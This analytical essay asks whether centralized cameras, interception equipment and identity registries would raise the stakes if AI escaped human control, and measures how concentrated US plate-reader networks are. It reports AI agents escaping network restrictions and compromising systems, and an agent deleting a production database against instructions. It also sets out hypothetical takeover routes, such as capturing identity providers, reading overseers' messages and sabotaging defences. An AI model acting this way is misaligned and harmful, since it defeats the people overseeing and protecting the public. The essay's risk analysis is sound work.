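# Does Centralized Surveillance Infrastructure Raise the Stakes of AI Loss of Control?

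## The question and the terms it needs

Surveillance infrastructure means the sensing, communications and identity systems that let an operator observe, track or identify people or machines at scale. It includes street cameras, the interception equipment inside telephone networks, and the registries in which states record their residents. Governments and companies run these systems to solve crimes, collect taxes and keep impostors out of accounts. Objections to them have mostly concerned privacy and the abuse of state power. Research on AI safety adds another possible objection. If AI systems escaped human control, existing systems for watching and identifying everybody might make matters worse, especially if they all depended on a single point. The same systems might also help people find such an AI and stop it.

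Governments face this question when they decide whether to build an identity registry, police departments when they decide whether to renew a camera contract, and AI safety organizations when they decide whether to use their money and credibility to oppose either one. Any of them can also ask for a different design. In the United States, cities and counties are now deciding whether to keep licence plate readers, roadside cameras that record the plates of passing cars. Secure Justice, a campaign group in Oakland, counts 214 cities and counties that have dropped the supplier Flock Safety since 2021, and 90 jurisdictions ended contracts in August 2026 alone, as TechSpot reported in *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026).

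Cities have handled these contracts differently. Albany, California, turned down a replacement contract with Motorola that would have kept fewer cameras, amid worries about privacy and immigration (Aleksey, *Flock is out*, 2026). In San Diego, a council committee voted unanimously to advance a proposal to cancel the city's Flock contract (McWhinney, *Council Takes First Step Toward Canceling Flock Contract*, 2026). Alexandria, Virginia, cancelled its contract first and then put rules for any future surveillance technology on the council's agenda (Belmore, *Alexandria cancels Flock contract; license plate cameras go dark Friday*, 2026). Privacy alone can be enough to decide whether a city buys or keeps such a system. The argument about AI loss of control matters most to a buyer who finds the other arguments closely balanced or has to choose between two designs.

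### What loss of control means

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "loss of control" for cases where one or more general-purpose AI systems are no longer under anyone's control and people could regain it only at extreme cost, or not at all. General-purpose systems, such as the models behind chatbots and software agents, can do many kinds of tasks. A government that uses AI to search its camera archive for dissidents may do terrible harm, but this is not loss of control because the government still controls the AI.

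Other bodies define loss of control more broadly. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, applies the term whenever people cannot count on being able to steer an autonomous AI, limit what it does or shut it down. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also uses a broad definition. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research point out that the Code arguably covers things that have already happened, such as a coding system wiping a production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. The narrower definition is more useful here because a central camera or identity system might do most of its damage by making recovery harder, and a definition that counts every program that violates its instructions would obscure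 that effect.

An incident in 2026 is hard to classify under these definitions. From May to July, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got past network restrictions, communicated between runs that should have stayed separate, and compromised parts of both OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps, according to the panel's summary of its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. Booth reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) that some observers called it the first real instance of a loss-of-control scenario, although the immediate consequences were limited. Bengio and colleagues' definition excludes it because people stopped the agents.

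Loss of control can be active or passive. In the active kind, an AI undermines human control, for example by hiding what it does, disabling a monitor or copying itself to computers its operators cannot reach. In the passive kind, people give up control without the AI undermining it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes how competition and trust lead people to delegate important decisions to AI systems until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. Both kinds could occur in surveillance systems. An AI might steal an administrator's password and use a city's cameras to learn when the security staff go home. Or a police force might let an AI rank its alerts, later let it dispatch the cars, and eventually dismiss the staff who knew how to check its choices.

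In these accounts, active loss of control usually starts with a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Such goals can arise by accident. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Misalignment does not necessarily lead to loss of control. Uuk and colleagues explain that a perfectly aligned system stays controllable, but that people may also keep control of an unaligned one if their safety measures are good enough.

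Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for loss of control: an AI must have sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives it the opportunity. They divide the environment into the importance of the systems the AI deals with, the channels through which it can affect the world, and the actions it is allowed to take. Surveillance infrastructure affects the third condition. A camera network can change what an AI with bad aims is able to reach, but it does not make an AI cleverer or give it bad aims.

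The likelihood of loss of control is still disputed. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of behaviours such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". That phrase describes the quality of the evidence and doesn't give a probability. None of the studies scored high on whether its findings would carry over to real use, and the models they tested date from mid-2025 or earlier. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still held that AI systems lacked the capabilities that loss of control would require. The OpenAI incident happened later, in real systems. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found all three conditions present in it but declined to predict severe loss of control.

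### How the three kinds of infrastructure work

Licence plate readers are a good example of a camera network. A camera on a pole or police car photographs passing vehicles, and an algorithm detects and reads their plates, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Federal Legislation and Oversight of Law Enforcement Use* (2026). The system adds the location, date and time, and sometimes the colour and make of the car, then uploads the record to a central database. Police can search the database by plate or location, or by type of vehicle if they have no plate number, according to *Automated License Plate Readers*, a guide by the digital rights group EFF. Several months of searchable records can reveal far more about a driver than one photograph, including where he sleeps and whom he visits.

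A lawful-interception facility is equipment in a telecommunications network that lets authorities obtain calls, messages or call records under a legal order. Suppose detectives suspect a man of fraud and a judge signs an order for his phone. The detectives send the order to his telephone company, where an employee enters his number into an administration system. That system instructs the switches that carry his traffic to copy it. When he makes a call, the switch connects him as usual and, without his noticing, sends a copy of the conversation and a record of the numbers and times to a server that passes both on to the police. In the United States, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires carriers to have this capability, and many other countries have similar rules. The facility is therefore in the network even when no order is in force, and the switches carry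 out the commands they receive whether or not a judge has authorized them.

Identity systems establish who somebody is and what that person may do. When an office worker opens her e-mail, the mail service often sends her browser to an identity provider, a service that her employer uses for all its applications. The provider checks her password, and perhaps a code from her phone, and returns a digitally signed statement of who she is. The mail service verifies the signature and lets her in. A national registry does a similar job for a whole population. A bank can send it a customer's identity number, sometimes with a fingerprint, to check that the number belongs to that customer.

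An identity provider is a chokepoint, meaning a part of a system that most activity must pass through, so whoever controls it can watch or stop that activity. Its logs record which services a person used and when. Unlike a camera network by itself, it also gives the power to act. Anyone with its signing key can enter accounts in other people's names, and changing a single record can shut a person out of every connected service at once.

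These systems can all serve population surveillance, which is the observation of people in general, most of whom are not suspected of anything. Plate readers, for example, record every plate that comes into view. AI monitoring is the observation of AI systems, chips and data centres. Examples include a developer logging an agent's actions and an inspector counting the chips in a data centre. Someone can want much more AI monitoring without wanting more street cameras.

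The separation is least clear in identity systems. Bengio and colleagues report that models could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent cloud computers, which an AI would need to pass to copy itself elsewhere. The finding is from early 2026 at the latest, and newer models are more capable. Still, it shows that checks on people can also obstruct an AI, and that an AI with the power to issue identities would face one fewer obstacle.

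### Four senses of centralization

A system is centralized when many of its parts depend on a single controller, data store, supplier or physical point. The controller is whoever has the authority to set rules and give commands, and the data store is where the records collect. A supplier matters largely through its update channel, which delivers new software to every device. A physical point may be a building, a cable or a power feed. A system can be centralized in one of these senses and dispersed in another, as two simplified cases show.

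| Sense | What to ask | Many towns, one vendor's cloud | National registry with in-house software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Who can give orders to the whole system? | Each town, for its own cameras | One ministry |
| Data store | Where do the records collect? | The vendor's cloud | One database, with a backup copy |
| Supplier or update channel | Whose software runs everywhere? | The vendor's | The ministry's own |
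| Physical point | Which single site would stop the system? | None, if the cloud spans several data centres | The main data centre, unless the backup can take over |

American plate readers come close to the case of many towns and one vendor. According to the Congressional Research Service, a crowdsourced map from an advocacy organization showed over 137,000 cameras at the end of August 2026 and attributed more than 80 per cent of them, or about 110,000, to Flock Safety. Such a map will miss some cameras and may favour a well-known brand, so the share is rough. Even so, counting by supplier instead of by customer turns a great many separate networks into one very large network and some minor ones.

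The table omits one complication, which is that a town may have less control over its own cameras than its contract suggests. Plymouth cancelled its contract with Flock after the cameras wrongly flagged a journalist, Feder, who recounts the events in *My City Canceled Flock's Contract* (2026). A month after the cancellation, the company still would not say when it would remove the cameras, and the police chief unplugged them. He had physical access to the cameras, but unplugging a camera only stops it from making new records and does not affect old records in a vendor's database.

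Spreading a system over several sites does not make it safe in every way. A cloud that spans several data centres is resilient in that it keeps working when one burns down, but a single stolen administrator's password may open all of them.

### Three meanings of higher stakes

People who worry that surveillance infrastructure raises the stakes of AI loss of control sometimes mean that it would make a loss of control more harmful, without making it more likely. Booth says something similar about the OpenAI incident, which could have been much worse inside a hospital or a power grid. An AI that controlled a camera network and an identity registry could find particular people, follow them and lock them out of their accounts. Without those systems, it would have to build the same abilities itself.

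"Raise the stakes" can also refer to the odds. Infrastructure might raise the chance of losing control and lower the chance of regaining it. For example, an AI might use interception equipment to read its overseers' messages and learn which tests they were planning. People who want to shut an AI down have to find one another, talk, and log in to the machines they mean to switch off. An AI that controlled the telephone network and the identity provider could interfere at each step.

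Stix and colleagues draw a similar distinction between severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, but only 12 were concrete enough to estimate economic damage. They used the same estimate for both severity and persistence, so their graph cannot show whether one can rise without the other. That would be the most useful thing to know when judging a surveillance system.

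The chance of losing control and the chance of regaining it overlap somewhat, because Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control already includes the difficulty of recovery. Under that definition, no loss of control has occurred if engineers cut off a rogue agent within a week, but the same episode may become one if the agent can keep them out. It helps to count a loss of control from the moment an AI first escapes its operators, and to ask separately what the infrastructure does before and after that moment.

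The same system can also reduce the danger in some ways and increase it in others. A central identity provider lets defenders revoke a rogue agent's credentials everywhere with one command, which improves the chance of regaining control. But if the agent captures the provider first, meaning that it gains use of the provider against the owner's interest, it can revoke the defenders' credentials with the same command. The answer therefore depends on how large each effect is.

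To assess a particular system, it makes sense to start with the general argument that central defences can turn against the people they protect, then measure how concentrated the system is, what a misaligned AI would gain from it, and how easily someone or something could capture it. The safety benefits of monitoring and central shut-off points come next, followed by the choice among designs. The last step is to weigh the risks against the benefits, using a break-even formula when nobody can put a firm number on the chance of losing control.

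## The argument that central defences can be turned against us

The argument against central defences is largely a reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) set out why civilization might one day need to watch everybody all the time. Six years later, Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, answered that a powerful AI could take over such a defence and use it to attack. Both arguments concern imagined systems far larger than a town's licence plate readers, so applying them to a decision about a real system takes further reasoning.

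### The case for watching everyone

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom thinks we have avoided drawing one so far by luck, and we cannot uninvent a technology once we have it.

His main example is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. A real bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to make. In his version, a student could have set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A government could try to keep the method secret, but physicists elsewhere would find it. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but some people would have hidden theirs. Sooner or later people would destroy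 cities out of nihilism, for ransom, or to see what would happen.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball. In Bostrom's more exact version, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. Devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

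- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone wants to forbid.
- The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

He calls the hypothesis an open question and does not try to prove it, though he thinks nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false.

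Bostrom arrives at surveillance by ruling out other general remedies. Giving up research altogether is unrealistic, and slowing the most dangerous kinds mostly just delays the danger. Censorship does not stop other people from making the same discovery, and punishment does not deter someone who is willing to die. He estimates that even halving the number of people who would destroy civilization would cut the risk from a weapon like the easy bomb by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many such people a catastrophe would take. If it could take anywhere from one person to a hundred thousand, with each power of ten equally likely, the range covers five powers of ten. Halving the number of such people reduces it by only 0.3 of a power of ten, so it averts the catastrophe in about 6 per cent of cases.

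The two remaining remedies are preventive policing, which would let a state stop almost any individual before they act, and global governance, which would let the world restrain states. Surveillance mainly supports preventive policing. It would do little to stop a government with strong reasons to strike first, and Bostrom thinks tighter control at home could make conflicts between states worse.

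### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" to show what intensive preventive policing might look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound to the cloud, where AI classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If the software detects something suspicious, it relays the feed to an officer at a monitoring station, who may question the wearer or send a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them, which includes most rooms and cars. Software blurs intimate body parts and can withhold faces and names until an investigation needs them. Both AI and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse.

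Bostrom's well-known cost figure assumes that the price of watching one person for a year falls to about US$140. Watching the whole world would then cost less than 1 per cent of global GDP. For the roughly 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the total would be about $1.1 trillion a year, which was under 1 per cent of world output at purchasing power parity (which adjusts for local prices) and about 1.2 per cent at market exchange rates. He does not derive the $140 from the costs of cameras, bandwidth and wages, so it is the price the system would have to reach, not an estimate of what it would cost. He expects savings on police, courts and prisons to more than cover the expense if the system works as advertised, but his calculation leaves out any loss from somebody taking the system over.

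Bostrom concedes this danger. Despots could use such a system to protect themselves from rebellion, and an intolerant majority could impose its views on everyone else. People who thought everything they did was recorded might become timid and conventional. A world government would be a single point of failure, because a bad ideology or interest group that captured it might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Building the system but leaving it on standby until an emergency would carry some of the same risk, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", because someone might activate it even if the builders never meant to. Still, he is reluctant to wait, since a black ball might come with only hours or days of warning and the system would take years to build.

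A footnote in the same paper gives a real example of central controls in the wrong hands. During the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, the coup leaders at one point held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases.

Bostrom lists only people among those who might capture the system, but an AI could also do so by taking control of the software that decides which feeds reach an officer. It could then hide its helpers and send the police after its opponents. Bostrom also points out that the authorities would not have to break anyone's encryption, because they could watch people type and read their screens. An AI that captured the system could watch people the same way, including the engineers trying to shut it down.

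Bostrom suggests "structured transparency" as a safeguard. Several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information she needed. He thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to this, but leaves open how likely it is to work in practice. He claims that the vulnerable world hypothesis adds a reason in favour of surveillance, about as strong as the hypothesis is probable, but he gives no overall verdict on surveillance.

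Milan Ćirković disputes this remedy in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, warning that expanded surveillance and policing could radicalize more people, even if the builders meant well. The title refers to a physicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to Earth after being persecuted. Ćirković would first map possible technologies to identify the dangerous ones in advance. By Bostrom's arithmetic, though, doubling or halving the number of people who want a catastrophe would change the risk only modestly. Radicalization seems more worrying among the system's own staff, because one embittered administrator might be able to hand over all of it.

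In *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, Catherine Brewer (2022) weighed the costs and benefits of surveillance and opposed a worldwide real-time system as things stand. Her conclusion is compatible with Bostrom's paper, which leaves that weighing to others. Her conclusion also allows for the narrower measures Bostrom suggests starting with, such as tracking key materials in biology laboratories and checking the people who work there.

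### Sheep and wolves

Buterin was answering *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its darker ending, an AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the world. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them spread quietly, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors.

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objects that the AI 2027 scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though it also has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the leading AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-best AI can install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings. He leaves aside whether AI will advance that fast or be dangerous by default.

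Airborne disease is Buterin's most detailed example. He suggests that cleaner air might cut transmission fourfold, tests that immediately tell people to quarantine might cut it threefold, and strengthening the immune system in the airways might cut it by a further factor of 1.5. Together, these measures would cut transmission by a factor of 18, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading. The numbers are rough guesses, and multiplying them assumes that the measures do not reduce each other's effect. But his argument does not require a perfect defence, because a high chance that an attack would partly fail might be enough to deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose.

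He calls this approach "armor the sheep" and contrasts it with "hunt down all the wolves". An air filter protects the people in a room whoever the attacker is. Hunting attackers requires the ability to observe a great many people and act against any of them. An AI that captured the controls of an air filter could do harm by turning it off, but one that captured a system for tracking people could use it to hunt them.

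Buterin has two objections to relying on a dominant power with universal surveillance. The first is that the plan is unworkable where no such power exists, and measures that one state takes for its own safety can look like threats to its neighbours. The second is that a powerful AI could "easily" subvert top-down defences and use them to attack. The case against central infrastructure depends on this second claim, but he gives it half a sentence and no example of how an AI would take over the defences.

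He says much more about what local defence requires. It can succeed on a large scale only under three conditions:

- Local authorities, human or AI, run physical security, and they are not all puppets of the hostile AI.
- The hostile AI cannot hack everyone's defences and disable them at once.
- It does not control the world's information so completely that nobody wants to make the effort of self-defence.

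Buterin thinks the condition about local authority may or may not hold. Some countries have national police commands and others have local forces. AI will force all of them to rebuild their physical security, and he fears that governments "could get lazy and all depend on Palantir", the American data-analysis company. He would prefer a mixture of locally developed and open-source technology. His worry about a common supplier would apply even if every town kept legal command of its own police.

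He expects defenders to win against hackers in the end. An attacker with the only superintelligent bug-finder would find many flaws, but if everybody had one, developers could use it to remove the flaws before releasing their software. He acknowledges that this is more optimistic than the mainstream opinion among very smart people in cybersecurity.

In the information domain, he wants a more fragmented internet and AI assistants that run on people's own devices and are loyal to them. A Taiwanese app that checks messages for scams on the user's phone is an early example. If there isn't time to equip everyone, he thinks equipping politicians, civil servants and other people who make important decisions may be enough.

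Buterin's claim that central defences are easy to subvert is hard to reconcile with his optimism about software security. If programmers can make a village's drone defences almost impossible to hack, they can presumably do the same for a ministry's. The claim makes more sense if the AI does not need to hack the system. A government that trusted the AI might give it the central system to run. If a hundred local authorities ran their own defences, the AI would have to win the trust of each one.

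Several local defences are also harder to defeat than one central system, provided they fail independently. If an AI has an even chance of defeating any one defence, it has an even chance against a single central system but less than one chance in a thousand of defeating all ten of a set of local ones. If the ten run the same software, one flaw may open all of them, which engineers call a common-cause failure, and the AI's chance of defeating all ten returns to about even.

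Buterin is still open to some central control. He wants to slow down superintelligent AI, and thinks the least intrusive way is probably a treaty on the most advanced hardware, which would mean monitoring chips rather than people. He also calls his arguments speculative and warns against acting as though they were nearly certain.

In a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that central control of AI itself is attractive because somebody can press a kill switch when the time comes. He also doubted whether a world of many competing AIs would be stable. If they all grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative power stays the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead keeps widening until one AI can overwhelm the rest. Local defence therefore depends on how quickly the leading AI pulls ahead, which the people who design police forces and identity registries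 cannot control.

### Can local defences hold?

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay on LessWrong and answered it point by point. He agreed with much of it, including the danger of treating a single dominant AI as the only way forward, but disagreed with other parts, such as the passage about sheep and wolves. He too would prefer to armour the sheep, but he thought this was not always possible and would decide case by case. Societies, for example, deal with murder by hunting murderers because giving everyone body armour would not be feasible.

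The murder example shows that a society needs some hunting, but not that the hunting must be central. A town's detectives can look for a killer without a national record of where everyone has been. Armour can also be central. If a country bought all its air filters from one company that could update them remotely, an AI that captured the update channel could turn them all off in one night. So a buyer has to consider both what a defence does to people and how much of it depends on one point.

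Kokotajlo thinks the best strategy for superintelligence is to make sure that the most powerful AIs at any given time are aligned. Weaker ones could perhaps be misaligned without disaster. He doubts that secure local systems would save anyone if the most powerful AIs were misaligned. France, for example, might protect its power grid and networks from hacking and still have to fight an army of robots built by the industries of the United States and China.

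If he is right, the design of camera networks and registries matters only for AIs that are misaligned and dangerous but still short of information, time or access. An aligned AI that remains in charge has no reason to turn these systems against anyone, and a misaligned one that is far enough ahead may not need them. It is unsettled how wide the range between these two cases is.

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, objected in a comment under Kokotajlo's post that AI would build the scenario's defensive technology, and that the best AIs would all belong to one coalition. If air filters or secure software would hinder a takeover, those AIs could fail to produce them or produce bad ones. He thinks Buterin's argument requires a world with many independent centres of power, and he is unsure that even hundreds of AI companies would provide one, because they would train their systems with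 similar methods on similar data. By the same reasoning, if a central identity system were replaced with ten local ones designed by the same AI, the ten may be less independent than they look.

The researcher Tom Davidson, also commenting under Kokotajlo's post, was not sure that an AI could sabotage defensive work without giving itself away. Developers could ask the AI and human experts to each list the 50 most promising defensive projects. A great idea that only the experts listed would be some evidence against the AI. Kokotajlo replied that the AI could fund plenty of showy projects and neglect the few that mattered, and people would never agree on whether this was sinister. Davidson conceded that a company probably would not put in that much effort. His test is more persuasive for defences that experts already understand, such as ventilation, than for new software that only an AI can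 check.

Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagreed about how much a six-month lag would matter. Kokotajlo feared that aligned AIs six months behind a misaligned leader would lose. Davidson answered that such a lag seemed fine, because rolling out broad physical infrastructure would take years, and so would an AI takeover. Slow rollout gives defenders time to catch up, but it also delays their work, since they have filters to install and networks to rebuild.

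Davidson's point also applies to surveillance, though no one in the exchange spelled this out. An AI that had to build its own cameras and compile its own register of the population would face those years of delay, but it would skip them if it could capture a network that a government had already built. On this reasoning, existing infrastructure is dangerous mainly because it saves an attacker time, and it saves the most time when it is slow to build and hard to do without.

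In the same thread, a commenter called Viliam suggested that an AI planning a biological attack could keep a list of everyone who used air filtering, then shoot those people while the virus killed the rest. The example is fanciful, but it shows that personal defences may depend on privacy, since a filter protects its owner less well if the attacker knows who has one.

Having many AIs might not help if they work together. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the thread, expected that several misaligned superintelligences with no aligned rival would probably coordinate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Davidson asked why one of them would not side with humans and betray the others. He argued that humans can offer deals backed by courts, while an AI that is breaking the law struggles to make credible promises. Finnveden favoured offering such deals but doubted that people would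 credibly promise enough.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI risk for many years, had a simpler doubt about relying on defensive technology. He thought that even defences that are possible and plainly useful tend not to arrive in time, and asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of the psychoses that chatbots induce. His doubt counts against any plan to remove a central defence before its replacement works.

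Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on AI safety, doubts that the opposite plan, centralizing power now and dispersing it later, can work. In *All Watched Over* (2026), he points to the long history of using threats, some of them real, to take away people's freedoms. There were Soviet spies in the McCarthy era, and the National Security Agency was dealing with real terrorists when Edward Snowden worked there, but he thinks that in hindsight the sacrifice of liberty was not worth it. His essay is mostly about who should control AI, but a registry may present a similar problem, because once banks, hospitals and employers all depend on it, its owner has little reason to break it up.

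### Five premises to test

For existing cameras, interception equipment and identity systems, the case for decentralizing comes down to five premises:

1. **Existing systems are concentrated.** The concentration may lie in the controller, data store, supplier or physical point.
2. **Capture would help a misaligned AI.** It would gain something that it could not get as quickly or cheaply in another way.
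3. **Capture is feasible.** The AI could break in, misuse authorized access or persuade somebody to transfer control.
4. **The safety benefits do not outweigh the danger.** These benefits include catching people who would help a rogue AI and cutting off the AI's own access.
5. **Workable alternatives exist.** A less centralized design can do enough of the same job at a bearable price, without a shared flaw that makes it just as easy to capture.

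The debate supports these premises unevenly. Davidson's point about delay is a reason to believe that capture would help, and Buterin asserts that it is feasible without showing how. Bostrom's argument bears on the safety benefits, but the largest benefit he describes would appear only once a black ball came within reach, and no present camera network is nearly as reliable as the system he has in mind. Demski and Yudkowsky give reasons to doubt that good alternatives will be ready. None of them tries to answer the factual question of whether existing systems are concentrated.

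A recommendation to decentralize depends on all five premises. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of being true, the whole case would have about a 33 per cent chance. The premises are not really independent, because a registry that holds more data about more people is more useful both to an AI that captures it and to investigators who use it properly. If only the last premise fails, the others may still be a reason not to build the system, or to collect less with it. The premises can also hold for an identity provider but fail for a camera network.

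## Measuring how concentrated and resilient a system is

Of the five premises, the claim that existing systems are concentrated is the easiest to check. A buyer can do most of the work with the contracts, a network diagram and a calculator, in four steps:

1. Divide the system into parts, such as cameras, software, storage and the search tool, and write down who owns, operates, supplies, updates and hosts each one.
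2. Choose a unit of coverage, such as cameras, stored records or enrolled people, and work out each party's share of it in each role.
3. Calculate a concentration score for each role.
4. Find the smallest number of parties whose compromise would give an attacker half the coverage.

The usual score is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to judge mergers. It is the sum of the squared percentage shares:

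H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The score is the sum of the squares of each party's percentage share, so one party that holds everything scores 10,000 and n equal parties score 10,000/n. Squaring gives large shares much more weight than small ones. A party with 60 per cent adds 3,600, while six parties with 10 per cent each add only 600 together. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal parties that would be just as concentrated. The American merger guidelines of 2023 treat a market as highly concentrated above 1,800, but that threshold concerns competition and doesn't indicate how much an attacker could do.

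### A worked example

Suppose that 200 towns own 50 cameras each, or 10,000 in total. Each town has a share of 0.5 per cent, so the score by owner is 200 × 0.5², or 50. Three vendors, with shares of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, supplied the cameras and still send them software updates. The score by supplier is 3,600 + 900 + 100, or 4,600, which is about as concentrated as 2.2 equal vendors. An attacker who wanted half the cameras would have to compromise either 100 towns or the largest vendor. This assumes that the vendor can reach every camera it has sold, which is true of a cloud service but may not be true of cameras that record to a local disk.

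The index and the count of parties can give conflicting results. If the vendors held 49, 49 and 2 per cent, the score would rise to 4,806, but the attacker would need two vendors instead of one. The count is easier to interpret because it is roughly the number of separate break-ins required. The index also reflects gradual changes that leave the count unchanged, such as a vendor growing from 55 to 80 per cent.

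The choice of unit can matter more than either formula. Suppose that 199 of the towns delete their records after seven days and one keeps them for five years. If all the cameras are equally busy, that town holds 1,826 days of records and the others together hold 1,393, so it has 57 per cent of all stored records. Counting stored records therefore reduces the minimum number of towns needed for half the coverage from 100 to one. Old records are less useful for finding where someone is now, but they are very useful for learning where that person usually goes.

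Sharing has a similar effect. If 150 of the 200 towns let one another search their cameras, an attacker with a login from any of the 150 can search 7,500 cameras. Each town still owns its cameras, so the score by owner stays at 50, but one town's login is now enough to reach half the coverage. A buyer should therefore add "who can search it?" to the list of roles.

### American plate readers

SlashGear's *How Many Flock Cameras Are In The US?* (2026) reports that there is no official count of American plate readers because Flock Safety and its competitors do not publish the numbers. Flock told reporters that it had over 120,000 cameras (Axios, *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras*, 2026), and two other counts are close to this figure.

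In December 2025, a security researcher, Joshua Michael, downloaded Flock's own device records, a file with 335,701 rows. *Flock's Camera Count Was Roughly Right* (2026), by DeFlock The USA, a group that campaigns against the cameras, found that about a third of the rows describe devices that Flock had only planned or had already taken out of service. Of the devices in service, 123,638 are plate readers. Another 15,807 are acoustic sensors, which a count of cameras would miss. The paper rejects the claim, made by people who counted every row as a camera, that Flock had at least twice as many cameras as it admitted.

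The other count comes from volunteers who log the cameras they see. In September 2026 their map had 142,848 active plate readers, of which 115,062, or about 81 per cent, were Flock's. The map's Flock count was 93 per cent of the number in Flock's records, which were nine months older. Axios (2026) gave a similar total for all brands, about 140,000, and Seets (2026), in *What We Know*, an analysis for the Pew Research Center, found more than 100,000 Flock cameras on OpenStreetMap, a map that anyone can edit. All three tallies probably share many of the same volunteers' entries, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the match with Flock's records.

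With 81 per cent of the cameras, Flock alone contributes about 6,490 to the index. The total would be about 6,870 if one company made all the other cameras, and would stay near 6,490 if many small companies did. Counting vendors makes the market look much less concentrated. *Beware of Other License Plate Surveillance Companies Besides Flock* (Stanley, 2026), an analysis for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), cites one analyst who identified 46 vendors, which would score 217 if they all had equal shares.

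The volunteers' map would have to be heavily biased towards Flock to change the conclusion that Flock has more than half of the cameras. The map shows 27,786 cameras from other companies, and Flock's share would fall below half only if the true number were above 123,638. The volunteers would have to have missed more than three-quarters of the other companies' cameras while finding nearly all of Flock's.

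The map also leaves out mobile cameras. According to Stanley, Motorola's commercial unit collects data from plate readers on tow trucks and other fleet vehicles, and claims 500 million reads a month from them. Flock claims 20 billion a month. By the companies' own figures, Flock is still far ahead of that unit, but the comparison omits reads from Motorola's police customers.

Ownership of the same cameras looks widely dispersed. Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, has more plate readers than any other county, according to Axios. Its roughly 4,000 readers are just under 3 per cent of the national total. If no owner spans several counties, no owner has a larger share than that, and the score by owner cannot be much above 300.

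These contracts make it unclear who the "owner" is. Customers lease the cameras from Flock, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Flock says that the data belong to the customer, but *Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup backed by a16z and Tiger* (Gioino, 2026, in Fortune) reports that the inspector general of the Los Angeles Police Department found an agreement that let the company keep data for five years and use them for any purpose "in Flock's sole discretion". Stanley says that neither Flock nor Motorola lets police departments store the data on their own computers. He argues that whoever holds the data controls them, unless end-to-end encryption keeps the holder from reading them.

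Police in Mountain View, California, discovered that Flock, which supplies their license plate cameras, had turned on a nationwide access setting without telling them (City of Berkeley, 2026). The setting gave several federal agencies access to the town's plate records, in violation of state law and the department's own policy. A statewide search feature had also been on for 29 of the town's 30 cameras. The department was formally in charge of who could search its data, but Flock could change that access without the department's knowledge. According to Berkeley's recommendations on surveillance technology, the city's own records would pass automatically to any company that bought Flock, so a merger could concentrate data stores further without any town making a decision.

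According to Stanley, Flock says that 75 per cent of its 5,000 police customers, or about 3,750 departments, take part in its national search. (ASIS International reports 7,000 police customers, and the difference is hard to explain without knowing how each figure was counted.) As in the worked example, a login at any one of those departments may reach cameras in thousands of other places. One login does not necessarily reach three-quarters of the network's cameras, because the 75 per cent is a percentage of departments and some customers limit what they share.

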